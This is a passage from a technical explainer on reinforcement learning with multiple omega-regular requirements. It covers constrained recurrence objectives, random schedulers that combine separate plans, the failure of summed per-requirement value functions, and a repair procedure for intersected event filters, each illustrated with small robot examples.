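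They obtain such an optimal policy by lowering β over time. Their theorem requires only that β tend to 0, but this isn't enough. If β is 2^(−i) at step i, the robot almost surely ends up staying in A forever, like the earlier robot whose chance of leaving its room halved at every step. The sum of the β values must also be infinite. With β = 1/(i+1), for example, the changes never stop.

### Constraints on recurrence

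A constraint lets the designer maximise the probability of meeting one requirement while keeping the probability of meeting another at or above a set level. Wagner, Witzman and Ong study this problem for agents that don't know the transition probabilities in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (2025). In one of their examples, an agent should reach a target while staying safe. One action is always safe but reaches the target only half the time, while the other enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If the designer requires safety with probability 0.9, the agent takes the riskier action a quarter of the time.

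Applied to the earlier example with three actions, the different rules lead to four different results:

| Rule | Actions | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest sum | a₃ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| goal 1 first | a₁ | 0.60 | 0 |
| goal 1 first, tolerance 0.05 | a₁ or a₃, by coin toss | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| highest goal 1, with goal 2 at least 0.4 | a₃ four times in five, otherwise a₁ | 0.52 | 0.40 |

When the requirements concern infinite runs, the agent may have to make one random choice at the start and keep to it. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent should visit a marked state infinitely often in as many runs as possible, but must eventually stop visiting it in at least 90 per cent of runs. A memoryless policy, even a random one, visits the state infinitely often with probability 0 or 1. Under the best policy, the agent chooses once, with probability 0.1 to keep visiting the state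 and with probability 0.9 to stay away from it.

In general, a mixture of two randomised memoryless policies is enough once the state includes the automata. If the constraint must hold with probability one, a single memoryless policy is enough. If the required probability is only 0.9, one robot in ten in a fleet may neglect the same requirement for its entire working life.

Separately translating the objective and the constraint into average rewards doesn't work in general, even if each translation is correct for a single requirement. Wagner and colleagues point out that a run can meet a requirement and still earn an average reward of 0, and policies that satisfy the constraint may have to produce such runs. Wagner and colleagues therefore build the two rewards together and add actions with which the agent commits to an end component.

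A revised version, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, focuses on two acceptance sets. The algorithm merges each maximal end component into one state and gives that state an extra action, "stay". Choosing "stay" leads to one of four outcomes, depending on whether the component meets both sets, only the first, only the second, or neither. The agent then only has to choose which component to stay in. Inside that component, it can move at random or use one bit of memory to alternate between the sets.

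This algorithm needs independent samples of every action in every state, so the learner must be able to try any action from any state at will. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs 1/p + B/ε² samples of each state-action pair, where ε is the permitted error, B is an upper bound on how long the agent can take to settle in a component, and p is the smallest positive probability of any move inside a component.

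No algorithm can avoid the dependence on p. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another leads to the target with an unknown probability β each time the agent tries it. If β is 0, the agent should take the first action, but if β is 0.001, it can succeed almost surely by repeating the second. Telling the two cases apart takes about a thousand tries. If the learner has no bounds on B and p, repeated runs of the algorithm still converge to the best policy, but the learner can't determine how close its current policy is to the best one.

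### Separate plans with a random scheduler

The methods described so far compute one policy for all the requirements, while the random scheduler of Avni and colleagues combines separate plans, one for each requirement. Any finite-memory plans work for "infinitely often" requirements, but other kinds of requirement need more coordination.

The scheduler can't enforce a safety requirement. Suppose one requirement forbids a place that the plan for another requirement regularly visits. If the scheduler keeps giving that plan a turn with some minimum probability, the agent will almost surely enter the forbidden place. Each plan therefore has to supply a list of the moves that are safe for its own requirement, and the plan whose turn it is picks a move on every list.

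Co-Büchi requirements, under which the agent must avoid certain states from some point on, create a different problem. One plan for the office robot might be to go to the left end of the building and stay there. Another plan, for a requirement that allows either end, might be to stay at the right end. Each plan meets its own requirement, but a robot that randomly mixes them wanders between the two ends forever.

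To prevent this, each plan randomly picks a path into a cycle that satisfies its own requirement. If another plan moves off this path, the original plan randomly picks a new one. All the plans eventually settle on the same cycle with probability one. The only information each plan needs is whether it had the last turn.

Avni and colleagues extend this idea to parity requirements, in which every state has a number and the largest number that recurs forever must be even. "Infinitely often" and "from some point on" are both special cases. Here each plan relies on guesses about what all the other plans will do and replaces them when one turns out to be wrong, so it must track which plan had each turn.

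The proofs cover strongly connected graphs in which moves have fixed outcomes and some run satisfies all the requirements. The designer supplies a plan for each requirement, and parity plans must also be given the number of other plans. Avni and colleagues don't analyse how long the plans take to agree, but they expect the time to be exponential in the size of the system.

### One value function per requirement

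A learner can also keep a separate value function for each requirement and add the values when choosing an action. Whether this works depends on the assumptions about the agent's later behaviour used to compute each value.

Suppose each value Q_i(s,a) is the return for requirement i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Because all the values are for the same policy, their sum is the value of the summed reward under that policy. The agent can improve its policy by choosing the action with the highest total and then relearning the values. Repeating this leads to the best policy for the summed reward, so in the patrol the robot still stays in one room.

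If each requirement's value is instead computed as if that requirement will control all later choices, the sum of the values can be wrong even when the summed reward is safe. Suppose a robot has to deliver three parcels, each to a different room next to a junction where it can also wait. Each delivery earns 1, and γ = 0.9. If the robot enters a room, it delivers one parcel immediately, and the values for the other two requirements each include a delivery two steps later. If it waits, all three values include a delivery on the next step.

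| Action at the junction | Sum of separate values | Value of the summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| enter a room | 1 + 2γ² = 2.62 | 1 + γ² + γ⁴ ≈ 2.47 |
| wait | 3γ = 2.70 | γ(1 + γ² + γ⁴) ≈ 2.22 |

The robot waits because waiting leaves all three rooms one step away. The same comparison applies at the next step, so it waits forever and delivers nothing. An agent that acts on the value of the summed reward enters a room at once and later delivers the other parcels. With n rooms, the sum of separate values for entering minus the sum for waiting is (1−γ)(1−(n−1)γ). This is negative when γ is above 1/(n−1), so the robot gets stuck above 0.5 with three rooms and never gets stuck with two.

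The agent can still use these separate values without adding them. At each step, a random scheduler can pick a requirement whose parcel is still undelivered, and the robot can take the best action for that requirement. With this method, the robot leaves the junction at once and eventually delivers every parcel.

Almanac learns its values for the policy that the agents are following, which also avoids an error that can occur in Q-learning when only accepting states are discounted. In an example by Hammond and colleagues, two actions both have a true value of 1, and one of them can lead back to the same state without a reward. A few lucky outcomes raise the estimate for the other action to 1.45. The learner then tries the looping action, and because each update uses the highest estimate in the state, five updates raise that action's estimate to 1.036. Later experience brings the other action's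 estimate back down to 1, but the looping action's estimate can never fall again because its updates can always use its own value.

### Repairing intersected filters

Event filters can fail in a similar way to separate values. In the earlier building with two one-way doors, separate filters let the robot wait in the hall forever, because each filter depends on the robot being able to use a door that the other filter blocks.

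If the program has finitely many states and its moves have fixed outcomes, the designer can repair this by repeating the check:

1. Start with all the states.
2. For each requirement, find the remaining states from which one or more moves through remaining states lead to its acceptance set.
3. Keep only the states that pass this check for every requirement. If this removes any state, go back to step 2.

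In the building, the first round removes the places behind the two doors, since each meets only one requirement. Waiting is then the only move left in the hall, and it meets neither requirement, so the second round removes the hall. The entrance and the workshop remain, and the robot can no longer enter the hall.

The procedure never removes a state from which a live run starts. From every state on such a run, the rest of the run is also live and visits every acceptance set again, so all its states pass every round. From each state that remains at the end, permitted moves lead to every acceptance set, so a uniform sampler produces a live run with probability one. The repaired filters therefore permit exactly the same moves as the component search.

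A learner that has only action values would have to relearn them all after each round, with the blocked moves removed. Errors could also build up. If one round wrongly removes a state that lies on every route to some acceptance set, the next round removes all the states that depend on it.
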